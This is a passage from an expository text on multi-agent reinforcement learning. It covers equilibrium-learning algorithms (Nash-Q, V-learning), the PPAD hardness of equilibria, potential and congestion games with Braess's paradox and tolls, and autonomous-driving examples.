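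Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q replaces the worst case with a Nash equilibrium. Each agent keeps a table for every agent, so it has to observe the others' rewards as well as their actions. At each update, it computes a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at the next state s′ and uses the equilibrium payoffs as the values of s′.

Their convergence proof needs strong conditions. Every stage game that arises during learning, including those built from half-learned estimates, must have an equilibrium of the same special type, and the agents must use that equilibrium in their updates. The type can be either a global optimum, where every agent gets its highest possible payoff at once, or a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no agent would be worse off if the others deviated. The bridge game has neither, because the two vehicles get their highest payoffs in different cells, and in each of the three equilibria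 a vehicle can be worse off if the other one goes when it should have waited.

Hu and Wellman also ran Nash-Q on two small grid games that violated these conditions. It converged consistently in the game with a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three.

### One ambiguous update

Suppose two vehicles are one step away from the bridge. Both hold their speed, receive no reward, and reach a state whose stage game is the bridge table from earlier. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and let the old estimates be zero. A's new estimate for "both hold speed" depends entirely on which solution it uses:

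| Solution of the stage game | Value to A | Target | A's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 3 | 2.70 | 1.35 |
| B goes, A waits | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Both randomise | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Fair traffic light | 2 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

All four are legitimate, and the choice among them affects earlier decisions. If A could take a detour worth 1.5 instead, it should approach the bridge under the first or last solution and take the detour under the other two. Worse, A and B may choose different solutions. If each uses the equilibrium it prefers, each values the crossing at 3, even though their combined payoff can never exceed 4, and both go and crash.

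A fixed selection rule does not fully solve this. If the rule picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the two crash-free equilibria tie at 4, so an error of 0.01 in one entry can change which one the rule picks and move A's target by 1.8. In single-agent Q-learning, the same error would move the target by at most 0.009. The shrinking argument fails because of this sensitivity, which is why Hu and Wellman needed their conditions.

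Correlated-Q, which Greenwald and Hall proposed in 2003, uses a correlated equilibrium of the stage game. A correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, because a linear program can find one, and it makes sharing the payoffs fairly easier. But a game usually has even more correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria, so Greenwald and Hall tested several rules for selecting one. Maximising the smaller of the two payoffs works at the bridge, where it selects the fair traffic light. Maximising the total does not settle the choice, because every lottery between "A first" and "B first" gives the same total. If each agent maximises its own payoff, they again expect 6 between them.

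In 2005 Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman constructed Markov games in which existing updates that rely on a table of action values cannot find a stationary equilibrium. The equilibrium in these games requires an agent to randomise with particular probabilities between actions it values equally, and the table does not determine those probabilities.

### The size of the joint table

All of these algorithms need a table entry for each joint action. Ten vehicles with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions in every state. A Nash-Q agent keeps ten tables, one for each vehicle, so it stores about 98 million numbers per state. If the vehicles could return to the same state ten times a second, trying each joint action there once would take more than 11 days. An eleventh vehicle would multiply the time by five. An independent learner needs only five numbers per state, regardless of the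 number of other vehicles.

### No-regret learning in one-shot games

In one-shot games, agents can reach a useful kind of equilibrium with only those five numbers. In a standard no-regret method, an agent keeps a weight for each of its actions and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by exp(ηu), where η is a step size and u is what that action would have earned against the others' actual choices.

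If payoffs are scaled between 0 and 1 and η is well chosen, an agent with A actions has an average regret of at most √(ln A / (2T)) after T rounds. With five actions, this bound falls to 0.05 after 322 rounds. The bound doesn't depend on the number of other agents.

If every agent's average regret is at most ε, then for each agent i and each fixed action a′,

(1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢᵗ) − (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(aᵗ) ≤ ε

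where aᵗ is the joint action in round t. Now imagine a device that draws one of the T past rounds at random and tells each agent to repeat what it did then. The inequality says that no agent gains more than ε by committing to a′ in advance, so the device is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Nobody has built the joint table. The policies may go on cycling as they do in matching pennies, because the guarantee concerns the record and not the latest policies.

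To use the record later, all agents must draw the same round from it. Suppose vehicle A went first in half of the recorded meetings and vehicle B in the other half. If both draw the same round, each earns 2 on average, but if each draws its own, they crash a quarter of the time and each averages −1.5.

### V-learning in Markov games

The same argument doesn't carry over directly to Markov games. Yorulmaz and colleagues explain that when an agent deviates, it also changes which states it will reach, and that this effect depends on the other agents' policies, which are still changing. An agent could run a no-regret method that treats each complete policy as a single action, but with 100 states and five actions per state, it would have to keep weights for 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

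V-learning, which Jin, Liu, Wang and Yu introduced in 2021, avoids this in games with a fixed number of steps H. Each agent keeps one value V_h(s) for each state and step, and runs a separate no-regret learner there over its own actions. On the t-th visit to state s at step h, having received reward r and moved to s′, it updates

V_h(s) ← (1 − αₜ) V_h(s) + αₜ [ r + V_{h+1}(s′) + bonus ]

with αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t). The bonus encourages exploration and shrinks with more visits. The local learner treats r + V_{h+1}(s′) as the payoff of the action the agent took.

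The method works backwards through the episode. At the last step, each state is a one-shot game, so no-regret learning applies directly. Once the values there settle, the step before is also close to a one-shot game, and so on. The choice of αₜ gives most weight to recent visits, when the value estimates for later steps were more accurate. The amount of training needed grows with the size of the largest individual action set, which is 5 in the ten-vehicle example, rather than with the product of all the set sizes, which is 9,765,625.

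V-learning's output is awkward to use. To play it, the agents first draw a common training episode. At each step, they draw one of the earlier visits to the current state, act with the policies they had at that visit, and continue from the episode in which it occurred. Every agent must therefore store its own past policies and make the same draws as the others. They can do this without communicating while acting if they agree on a random seed in advance. But their behaviour depends on the history of draws as well as the current state. Yorulmaz and colleagues add that V-learning gives no guarantee about regret during training.

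Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, give an algorithm that learns a rule depending only on the state and the step number. The number of samples it needs grows linearly with the number of agents. The agents need shared randomness both during training and afterwards.

### PPAD and the hardness of Nash equilibrium

Researchers settle for coarse correlated equilibria mostly because nobody knows a fast way to find Nash equilibria in general, and there is good reason to think none exists. NP-completeness, the usual notion of a hard problem, doesn't fit here because it applies to questions whose answer might be no. A Nash equilibrium always exists, so the difficulty lies only in finding it.

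Complexity theorists describe that difficulty with the class PPAD, which is based on a puzzle called End-of-the-Line. The puzzle uses a graph with 2ᵐ points, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Two small circuits compute the points before and after any given point. One point has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. That line must stop somewhere, so another endpoint exists, but following the arrows to it might take about 2ᵐ steps. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to finding such an endpoint. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it is also in the class. "Fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

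Finding a Nash equilibrium to a suitable accuracy is PPAD-complete even in one-shot games with two players. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* proves that finding an approximate equilibrium in stationary policies is also PPAD-complete when the game has multiple states.

### When coarse correlated equilibria become hard

In a one-shot game, a linear program finds an exact coarse correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that finding one in discounted general-sum Markov games is PPAD-hard if the joint policy must be stationary, meaning that it uses the same rule at every visit to a state. The problem is hard even with two players, a constant discount factor and a constant approximation error.

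Their proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player's action matters in each state. A shared signal has nothing to coordinate there, so a coarse correlated equilibrium reduces to a Nash equilibrium and is just as hard to find. The difficulty depends on what kind of rule the agents may use:

| The joint policy may depend on | Computing it in a known game | Learning it from experience |
|---|---|---|
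| Current state only | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| State and step number | Polynomial, working backwards | Polynomial, with shared randomness |
| The whole history | Polynomial | Polynomial, by V-learning |

If policies can depend on the step number, an algorithm can solve the last step first and work backward. Stationary policies ignore the step number, so the algorithm has no last step to start from. Because the value of a state may depend on a state that leads back to it, the algorithm has to find consistent values and policies for all states at once.

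The hardness result at constant error applies to equilibria that hold from every state. For the weaker equilibria that need to hold only on average over starting states, Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness when the permitted error shrinks as the number of states grows. They extended this result to constant error under a conjecture called PCP for PPAD. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, but still treats it as a hypothesis.

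*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is still PPAD-complete without turn-taking, when a single player controls all the transitions and both players affect the rewards. This holds even with two actions each, and in these games correlation does matter. But the agents can find a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently if they may draw a random seed at the start and use it to select a complete stationary policy for each of them, so the difficulty lies in fitting the correlation into a fixed rule for each state.

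### Learning with no shared randomness

The positive results so far let agents share random draws. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, studied the case where they can't. Fully independent agents that train for T episodes produce T joint policies, and the agents randomise separately within each one. If every agent has low regret, the uniform distribution over these policies is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

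The hardness proof repeats a difficult one-shot game H times. A deviating player watches the early rounds and gives more weight to the policies on the list that predicted them well. The total error of its forecasts grows only like √(H log T), so if H is large compared with log T, most forecasts are good and the player can best-respond to them. At an equilibrium, this deviation must gain the player almost nothing, so in some round the forecast strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium of the difficult game. A fast algorithm for producing such a list would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly. The proof does not apply to V-learning, which makes new shared draws at every step, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with H.

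Yorulmaz and colleagues (September 2026) ask how well fully independent agents can still do. Their agents see none of the others' policies, rewards or random bits. At each state and step, an agent runs an optimistic no-regret update. The step size at step h of an H-step episode is

η_h = η₀ T^(−(3(H−h)+1)/(3H+1))

so agents learn slowly at early steps and quickly at late ones. With H = 3 and a million episodes, the last step's learning rate is about 4,000 times the first's. A change at an early step alters which states the agents visit later, and the slow early learning gives the later learners time to keep up. This separates time scales within each agent instead of giving different agents different speeds.

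This schedule produces the T^(−3/(3H+1)) error bound mentioned earlier, which covers deviations that depend on the whole history. The first version assumes that after each episode an agent learns the exact value of each of its actions in every state. In the second, agents see only their own states, actions and costs, and they hold their policies fixed for blocks of episodes while they estimate the values. The proof for this version requires that exploration reaches every state often enough. In experiments on four small games, including a routing game and a three-player public-goods game, the error fell under both versions.

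For discounted games, the agents ignore everything after a cut-off L, which grows only with log(1/ε) for a target error ε. The bound on the number of episodes is then roughly (1/ε) raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε). This growth is quasi-polynomial, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and ε equal to 1% of the largest possible total cost, L is 51, and the bound still exceeds 10⁶⁶ episodes even if we set its large constant factor to 1. The experiments suggest that learning can be far faster than the bound.

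Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any fixed discount factor and any polynomial limit on the length of the list, there is an error level, shrinking polynomially as the game grows, that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve in all games. This holds even for a central computer that knows the whole game, provided that it outputs such a list. In broad terms, the lower bound rules out anything faster than quasi-polynomial time, which is consistent with the upper bound, but the two don't match exactly and the precise complexity remains open.

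### Whether "ETH for PPAD" survived October 2026

That lower bound rests on "ETH for PPAD", the hypothesis that solving End-of-the-Line takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the length of the description of the two circuits. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of a power of log n.

The name comes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerned a different problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each, and ETH said that this takes time exponential in the number of variables n. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

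2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The saving in the exponent is thus slightly less than a factor of √log n. ETH allowed no such saving, but *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the refutation does not directly contradict ETH for PPAD, because the original formulation of that hypothesis already permits factors of this size. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) also still relies on the version of ETH for PPAD with polylogarithmic slack.

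The hypothesis would now be false without the slack, because an End-of-the-Line puzzle can be written as a 3-SAT formula whose size is proportional to that of the circuits, so the new algorithms solve it faster too. The version with slack has been neither proved nor refuted. Proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

The lower bound of Yorulmaz and colleagues would hold even under a weaker assumption than the hypothesis. It uses a reduction by Rubinstein that turns a puzzle of length M into a two-player game with roughly 2^√M actions. A polynomial-time algorithm for the games would therefore solve the puzzle in roughly 2^(c√M) steps, for some constant c. Knowing that the puzzle takes, say, 2^(M^0.6) steps would be enough to rule that out. Savings like those of October 2026 would have to be vastly larger to threaten the conclusion.

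### What hardness implies for a particular game

A hardness theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works on every game in a class, unless some widely believed assumption is false. The difficult games in these proofs are artificial. Farina and colleagues, for instance, build theirs from small components that make the players' incentives imitate logic gates. A motorway merge might contain no such components. A hard class can also contain easy subclasses, such as two-player zero-sum games and some models of congestion.

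Accepting a larger error helps less as the number of players grows. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Deng and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games that leaves neither player able to gain more than about 0.31 by changing strategy. As players are added, the known guarantees weaken towards an error of 1, which any behaviour satisfies. Assuming ETH for PPAD, Deng and colleagues prove that for every error below 1, even 0.99, there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm achieves that error in all games.

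These limits also apply to a central planner with the full payoff table, so more data or a larger neural network would not remove them. In a common design, each vehicle runs its own trained network, which maps the current state to action probabilities, and the vehicles share no signal. Each network is then a stationary policy, and the natural target is a Nash equilibrium, the hardest of the targets above. Giving the vehicles a common random seed and a clock makes the general problem easier.

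Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one. The check only requires computing a best response for each agent, or training a challenger if the game is too large to compute one exactly. An engineer can therefore use a learning method that has no general guarantee and measure how exploitable its solution is in the specific game.

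## Congestion and potential games, where selfish learning settles

The hardness theorems still allow some subclasses of games to be easy, and congestion games are one of them. In a congestion game, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many agents use it. Agents that take turns lowering their own costs can't cycle as the interceptor and evader did, because each improvement lowers a single shared function, called a potential, by the same amount.

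### Exact potential games

An exact potential game has a function Φ of the joint action such that, whenever one agent i changes its action from aᵢ to aᵢ′ and the others keep theirs,

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff. The same Φ must work for every agent. The one-lane bridge has such a function: 0 if both vehicles go, 8 if both wait, and 11 if exactly one goes. If B goes, A gains 11 by waiting instead of going (1 instead of −10), and Φ also rises by 11. If B waits, A gains 3 by going, and Φ rises from 8 to 11.

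Matching pennies has no potential. If both agents start on the northern route, the evader gains 2 by switching south, the interceptor gains 2 by following, and two more such moves return both to where they started. Φ would have to rise by 2 with each move, so it would need two values, 8 apart, for the same pair of routes.

Suppose the agents in a potential game take turns, and each changes its action only if it gains. Every change raises Φ, so no joint action can occur twice. A finite game has finitely many joint actions, so the changes must end at a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. The agents don't need to know Φ or each other's payoffs, but they do need to take turns. If both vehicles at the bridge are waiting and respond simultaneously, both go, and at the next meeting both wait again. The process can also be slow. Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2023) warn in *Game Projection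 and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* that the number of best-response calculations can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has a potential. With costs instead of payoffs, agents push it down:

Φ(a) = Σₑ [ cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(nₑ) ]

Here nₑ is the number of agents using resource e, and cₑ(k) is the cost to each user when there are k of them. If the resources are roads, Φ is the total travel time drivers would have if they entered each road one at a time and each driver's time were fixed on entry. When a driver leaves road e for road f, the sum loses its last term for e, cₑ(nₑ), and gains the term c_f(n_f + 1). These are the driver's own travel times before and after the move, so Φ changes by exactly as much as the driver's travel time does. This change does not include the delay the move causes other drivers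 on road f.

### Braess's paradox and the price of anarchy

Because of that omission, a stable outcome can be bad. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End by one of two routes. The route through A begins with a road that takes flow/100 minutes, where flow is the number of drivers on it, and ends with a road that always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in reverse order. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

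The city then opens a free, instantaneous shortcut from A to B. A flow-dependent road takes at most 40 minutes even with every driver on it, so every driver prefers it to a 45-minute road. All 4,000 take Start–A–B–End, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to either old route would need 85 minutes. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect, now called Braess's paradox, in 1968.

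| | Drivers on shortcut | Average time (minutes) | Rosenthal's potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium before the shortcut | 0 | 65 | 220,020 |
| Equilibrium with the shortcut | 4,000 | 80 | 160,040 |
| Lowest average time with the shortcut | 500 | 64.7 | 208,148 |

The potential falls while everyone's journey gets longer. The first driver to leave the A route for the shortcut saves almost 25 minutes and delays about 2,000 others by 0.01 minutes each, or 20 minutes in all, so the switch reduces total travel time. Once 500 drivers have switched, 250 from each route, the next driver to switch delays the others by as much as he or she saves, and every later switch increases the total.

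The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. In this network, it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and travel times rise linearly with flow. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) lists extending such bounds to games with changing states as an open question.

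A toll can correct the drivers' incentives if it equals the delay that one more driver imposes on the others. At the best flow, 2,250 drivers use each flow-dependent road and an extra driver would delay each of them by 0.01 minutes, so the toll should be worth 22.5 minutes. With that toll on both roads, travel time plus tolls comes to 67.5 + 22.5 = 90 minutes on each outer route and 45 + 45 = 90 minutes on the shortcut route, so nobody gains by switching. The average travel time is 64.7 minutes, but the drivers also pay tolls worth about 25 minutes on average, so they are better off than before the toll only if enough of the revenue returns to them.

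*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves that fixed tolls of this kind also work when drivers learn their routes. As the learners become more patient, their total travel time approaches the optimum, whereas without tolls it is only guaranteed to be at most 4/3 of the optimum. If the tolls are slightly wrong, the excess travel time is at most twice the largest error in any route's toll, with total traffic scaled to 1. The designer also may not need to know the whole network. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) notes that tolls based only on each road's own cost function have guarantees similar to those of tolls based on system-wide information.

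### Learning the tolls while drivers learn the roads

A designer who doesn't know the right tolls in advance faces a problem with two levels. The designer picks tolls τ, the drivers settle at an equilibrium x\*(τ), and the designer wants to

minimise C(x\*(τ)) over τ, where C is the total travel time.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg problem, in which a leader commits first and followers respond. A designer who adjusts the rewards of robots or software agents faces the same problem. To improve the tolls τ by gradient steps, the designer needs to know how changing them shifts the equilibrium, which can't be learned from any single driver's experience.

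One approach is to let drivers settle after every trial, as *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) does for a planner who manages intersections without charging money. Its algorithm perturbs all the planner's settings at once, computes the resulting equilibria, and moves towards the better result. This took 30,000 steps, 60,000 equilibrium calculations and about two days on a workstation. On real roads, the planner would have to wait for drivers to change their habits in place of each calculation. Faster methods exist for simulated problems. *A Barrier-Metric First-Order Method for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reports a toll benchmark with a two-second limit, in which its method remained competitive while several more exact ones became too slow to make many updates on larger problems.

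The alternative is to adjust the tolls gradually while the drivers keep learning. In the 4,000-driver network, suppose the designer observes the flow on each flow-dependent road and aims for a toll of flow/100, the delay that one more driver would cause at that flow. If the designer sets the toll to this value each time the drivers settle, it goes from 0 to 40 and then alternates between 20 and 25 indefinitely. If the designer moves it only a tenth of the way each time, it comes within a minute of 22.5 after 15 updates.

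This same separation of time scales left the interceptor with a co-player that flipped between two extremes. It works better here because each toll gives the drivers a single equilibrium flow on every flow-dependent road, a condition that matching pennies violates.

*Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) simulated a toll that changes during learning. The network was a variant of Braess's with three routes, and the middle route used the shortcut. Without a toll, the equilibrium put 25%, 50% and 25% of drivers on the three routes, with an average payoff of −8.5. The toll τ applied to the middle route and followed the rule

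dτ/dt = x₂ − 0.01τ

where x₂ is the share of drivers on that route. At rest, the toll is 100 times this share, so even a few shortcut users keep it high. The simulation paired three learning rules with three starting points, one of which had 90% of drivers on the middle route. Under all three, the drivers approached an even split between the outer routes. The designer did not need to know exactly how drivers trade money against time.

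However, this rule nearly empties a shortcut that someone must already have identified as the problem, rather than searching for the lowest travel time. In the 4,000-driver network, the resulting travel time would be 65 minutes, close to the optimum of 64.7, but in another network the shortcut might be worth using heavily.

### Markov potential games

Route choice in these examples is a one-shot game. For games with changing states, Leonardos and colleagues define a Markov potential game by applying the same condition to whole policies. For every starting state s and every change of policy by one agent,

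Vᵢ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

The gradient of agent i's value with respect to its own policy therefore equals the gradient of Φ with respect to that policy. If all the agents take gradient steps on their own values at the same time, their combined step is an ordinary gradient step on Φ, even though none of them can see Φ. Matching pennies has no such Φ, because the interceptor's gradient is 4b and the evader's is −4a, and no single function has both as its partial derivatives.

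With small enough steps, Φ rises even when all agents update at once, so they no longer need to take turns. Leonardos and colleagues show that wherever Φ is nearly flat, the agents are nearly at a Nash equilibrium. This is because, with the others' policies fixed, a policy that small changes cannot improve is already a best response, provided that the starting states give enough coverage.

They prove that some policy along the way is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, within

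T = 16 n γ D² S A Φₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

steps of size (1 − γ)³/(2nγA). Here n is the number of agents, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions any agent has, and Φₘₐₓ a bound on the potential. D is large if some policy often visits states that are rare among the starting states. The explicit dependence on n is linear. Φₘₐₓ may also grow with n, but at most proportionally, because one can change the agents' policies one at a time and each change moves Φ by a bounded amount. The total is then at most quadratic in n, whereas the number of joint actions grows exponentially. This bound assumes exact gradients. When agents estimate gradients from sampled play, the dependence on the error worsens from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁶.

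These numbers are very pessimistic. Leonardos and colleagues simulated eight agents choosing among four locations, with γ = 0.99. Agents earned more in crowded locations, but if more than four chose the same one, everyone's rewards dropped until they spread out to at most two per location. The theoretical step size was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, but the agents learned the expected equilibrium in all ten runs with a step size of 10⁻⁴, about 6,000 times larger. At 10⁻³ they no longer converged consistently.

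### Why a potential at every state is not enough

A game can be a potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give a counterexample with two states. In the first, agent A always receives 2 and agent B receives 0, and in the second these payoffs are reversed. Each state is trivially a potential game because the actions don't affect the immediate rewards. But the actions do determine the next state. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state stays the same if the picks match and switches if they differ.

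In the first state, A wants the picks to match and B wants them to differ. This is matching pennies over where to go next, so no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium. Every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium, so this game isn't one. In another example, the agents' interests are broadly aligned, but no exact potential of this kind exists because their actions affect how long they stay in each state. A weaker potential, which matches only the direction of each agent's gain, does exist. Gradient learning still converges in such games if the potential is smooth, but no convergence rate is known.

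When every state is a potential game, either of two extra conditions is sufficient: the agents' actions have no effect on the next state, or all agents receive identical rewards. Vehicles usually meet neither condition. The eight-agent simulation doesn't meet them either, since crowding changes the state, so its success doesn't directly test the theorem.

### Near-potential games and learning from one's own costs

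Real games will rarely satisfy an exact equation, so recent work allows an error α. In a near-potential game, or α-potential game, an agent's gain from changing its policy differs from the change in Φ by at most α. A joint policy that maximises Φ is then an α-approximate Nash equilibrium, because any policy change that gained an agent more than α would also raise Φ above its maximum. If an optimiser gets only within λ of the maximum, the result is a (λ + α)-approximate Nash equilibrium, as *α-RACER* (2024) proves for a car-racing game.

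The size of α matters because every game with costs between 0 and 1 is a Markov α-potential game if α is as large as 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99 (Etesami, 2026, *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*).

Etesami also studies agents that know much less than those in the original theorem. Each one sees only the state, its own actions and its own costs, and the game never resets. The error is how much an agent could gain by deviating, averaged over training. If agents hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the error falls roughly as T^(−1/4). If they update at every step, it falls as T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as much experience instead of 16 times. Neither bound includes the factor D, which can grow with the number of states.

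The error may not go to zero, because it also includes terms that depend on α, on bias in the agents' estimates, and on how strongly one agent's action can change the next state. These terms are small in one family of congestion games, where each resource has its own state and that state depends only weakly on how many agents use it. Etesami's example is a set of machines shared by people who each want their own jobs finished quickly. An earlier method for this family required a central computer to find an equilibrium of a large matrix game at every update. On a narrow road, where one braking car affects everyone behind it, the bound may not be very informative.

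### How close driving is to a potential game

*How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) divides a driver's costs into personal ones, such as discomfort from hard braking, and joint ones, such as closeness to other cars, and notes that the resulting games are often potential games. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) extends this idea to Markov games in which each vehicle's movement depends only on its own actions and the collision cost is the same for both vehicles in a pair.

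Yan and Liu trained one policy, shared by nine vehicles, by maximising the potential directly. One vehicle had to merge from a ramp into a lane with the other eight. In 500 simulated test scenarios, it never crashed or failed to merge when the others used either the learned policy or a standard rule-based driver model. They do not report the same result against cars that hold a constant speed and never react.

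Their proof appears to have a gap, though. It assumes that when one vehicle changes its policy, the other vehicles' trajectories stay the same. This is true if the others ignore that vehicle, but the trained policies observe the distance and speed of the cars ahead and behind, so they react. If one car learns to brake harder, the car behind brakes too, and its ride becomes less comfortable. The proposed potential includes that loss of comfort, but the first car's reward does not. The simulation results don't depend on the proof, but they don't show that driving with reactive policies is a Markov potential game.

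Unequal costs are another problem. Liu and colleagues give right-of-way rules and a small car merging next to a large truck as examples. They replace the game with the nearest potential game, which they find by least squares, and then check whether its equilibria are also equilibria of the original.

They tested this on three simulated cars in two lanes, where the rear car was about to run into a slower one. Changing lanes cost 1, a collision risk cost 4 per time step, and violating priority cost 1. The replacement changed costs by at most 0.125, while the equilibria could tolerate changes of up to 0.5, so both equilibria survived. The potential also favoured the one in which the rear car changes lanes, as the priority rule requires. (Which equilibrium learners reach without such a rule is a separate question.)

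The calculation took 0.05 seconds, but this game has only eight joint actions. The method needs a table of the costs of every joint action, and that table grows as quickly with the number of vehicles as the tables in Nash-Q. The tolerance also tends to shrink when vehicles choose among finely spaced accelerations instead of a few distinct options, such as yielding or proceeding.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid both the table and the problem of reactions by restricting each vehicle's policy to its own state and the time. Vehicle i puts a weight λᵢⱼ on being close to vehicle j. The error α is at most proportional to the largest value, over all vehicles i, of

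Σⱼ | λᵢⱼ − λⱼᵢ |

so it is zero when the weights are equal within every pair.

Rescaling can remove some of this error, because multiplying all of a vehicle's costs by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best for it. If a car puts weight 4 on a truck and the truck puts weight 1 on the car, multiplying the truck's costs by 4 makes the weights equal. For a larger group, rescaling can make the potential exact if the product of the weights around every loop of vehicles is the same in both directions. Rescaling fails if A puts twice as much weight on B as B puts on A, and the same holds for B with C and for C with A. It also fails if only one of two vehicles ignores the other, as under absolute priority.

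Hu and colleagues tested rescaling on nine simulated vehicles of three sizes, with weights that nearly satisfied the loop condition. Without rescaling, one of the large vehicles could deviate from the computed policy and cut its cost by 64.7%. With rescaling, no vehicle could cut its cost by more than 4% by deviating. Small departures from the loop condition are therefore manageable, but the experiment did not test large ones.

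The equilibrium may still be poor for the group. When the weights are equal and costs are non-negative, Hu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium selected by the potential has a cost at most twice the optimum. For the nine vehicles' weights before the small random changes, the bound rises to nearly 1,000 times the optimum. The true loss may be far smaller, but the theorem does not rule out a large one.

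Some vehicles can be given priority while collision costs stay equal. In a simulated crossing with eight vehicles, Hu and colleagues did this by penalising vehicles on the major road 30 times as heavily for departing from their target speed. Each vehicle's penalty depends only on its own speed, so the game still has an exact potential. The major-road vehicles kept close to their target speeds, the first vehicles on the minor road sped up to clear the crossing, and the ones behind them waited.

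## Training a team together and letting its members act alone

When all agents receive the same reward, the team's expected return is an exact potential, so no agent can gain at the others' expense. The designer can also train the whole team in one simulator, where a single program has access to every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent has to act on its own observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

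Suppose two warehouse robots stand at opposite ends of a heavy pallet. Each can Lift, Wait or Tidy the aisle. The team earns 8 if both lift and loses 16 if only one lifts, which spills the load. Otherwise it earns nothing.

| | B lifts | B waits | B tidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A lifts** | 8 | −16 | −16 |
| **A waits** | −16 | 0 | 0 |
| **A tidies** | −16 | 0 | 0 |

A program that controlled both robots would find the 8 at once. It is harder to give each robot its own rule that leads there. When agents also see only part of the state, the problem becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, point out that no algorithm can find an optimal policy for every such problem when the horizon is infinite, so practical methods cannot guarantee one in every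 case.

### What the critic sees and what each policy sees

Many methods train two networks per agent: a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates returns and serves only to train the policy. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), in which the critic has far more information than the policy. Agent i's policy μᵢ maps its own observation oᵢ to an action, such as a steering angle. Its critic Qᵢ takes the actions of all the agents and a description x of the state, which may simply be everyone's observations. The policy's parameters θᵢ move in the direction

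∇J(θᵢ) = E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ)/∂aᵢ ], evaluated at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

The first factor is the change in agent i's action when its policy parameters change, and the second is the change in estimated return when that action changes slightly. With ten vehicles that each observe 20 numbers and set two controls, a critic has 220 inputs and a policy has 20, and only the policies are installed in the vehicles.

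Knowing all the actions removes one source of non-stationarity, since experience stored with the joint action stays valid when policies change. The critic's training target still moves, though:

y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′), with each aⱼ′ = μⱼ(oⱼ′)

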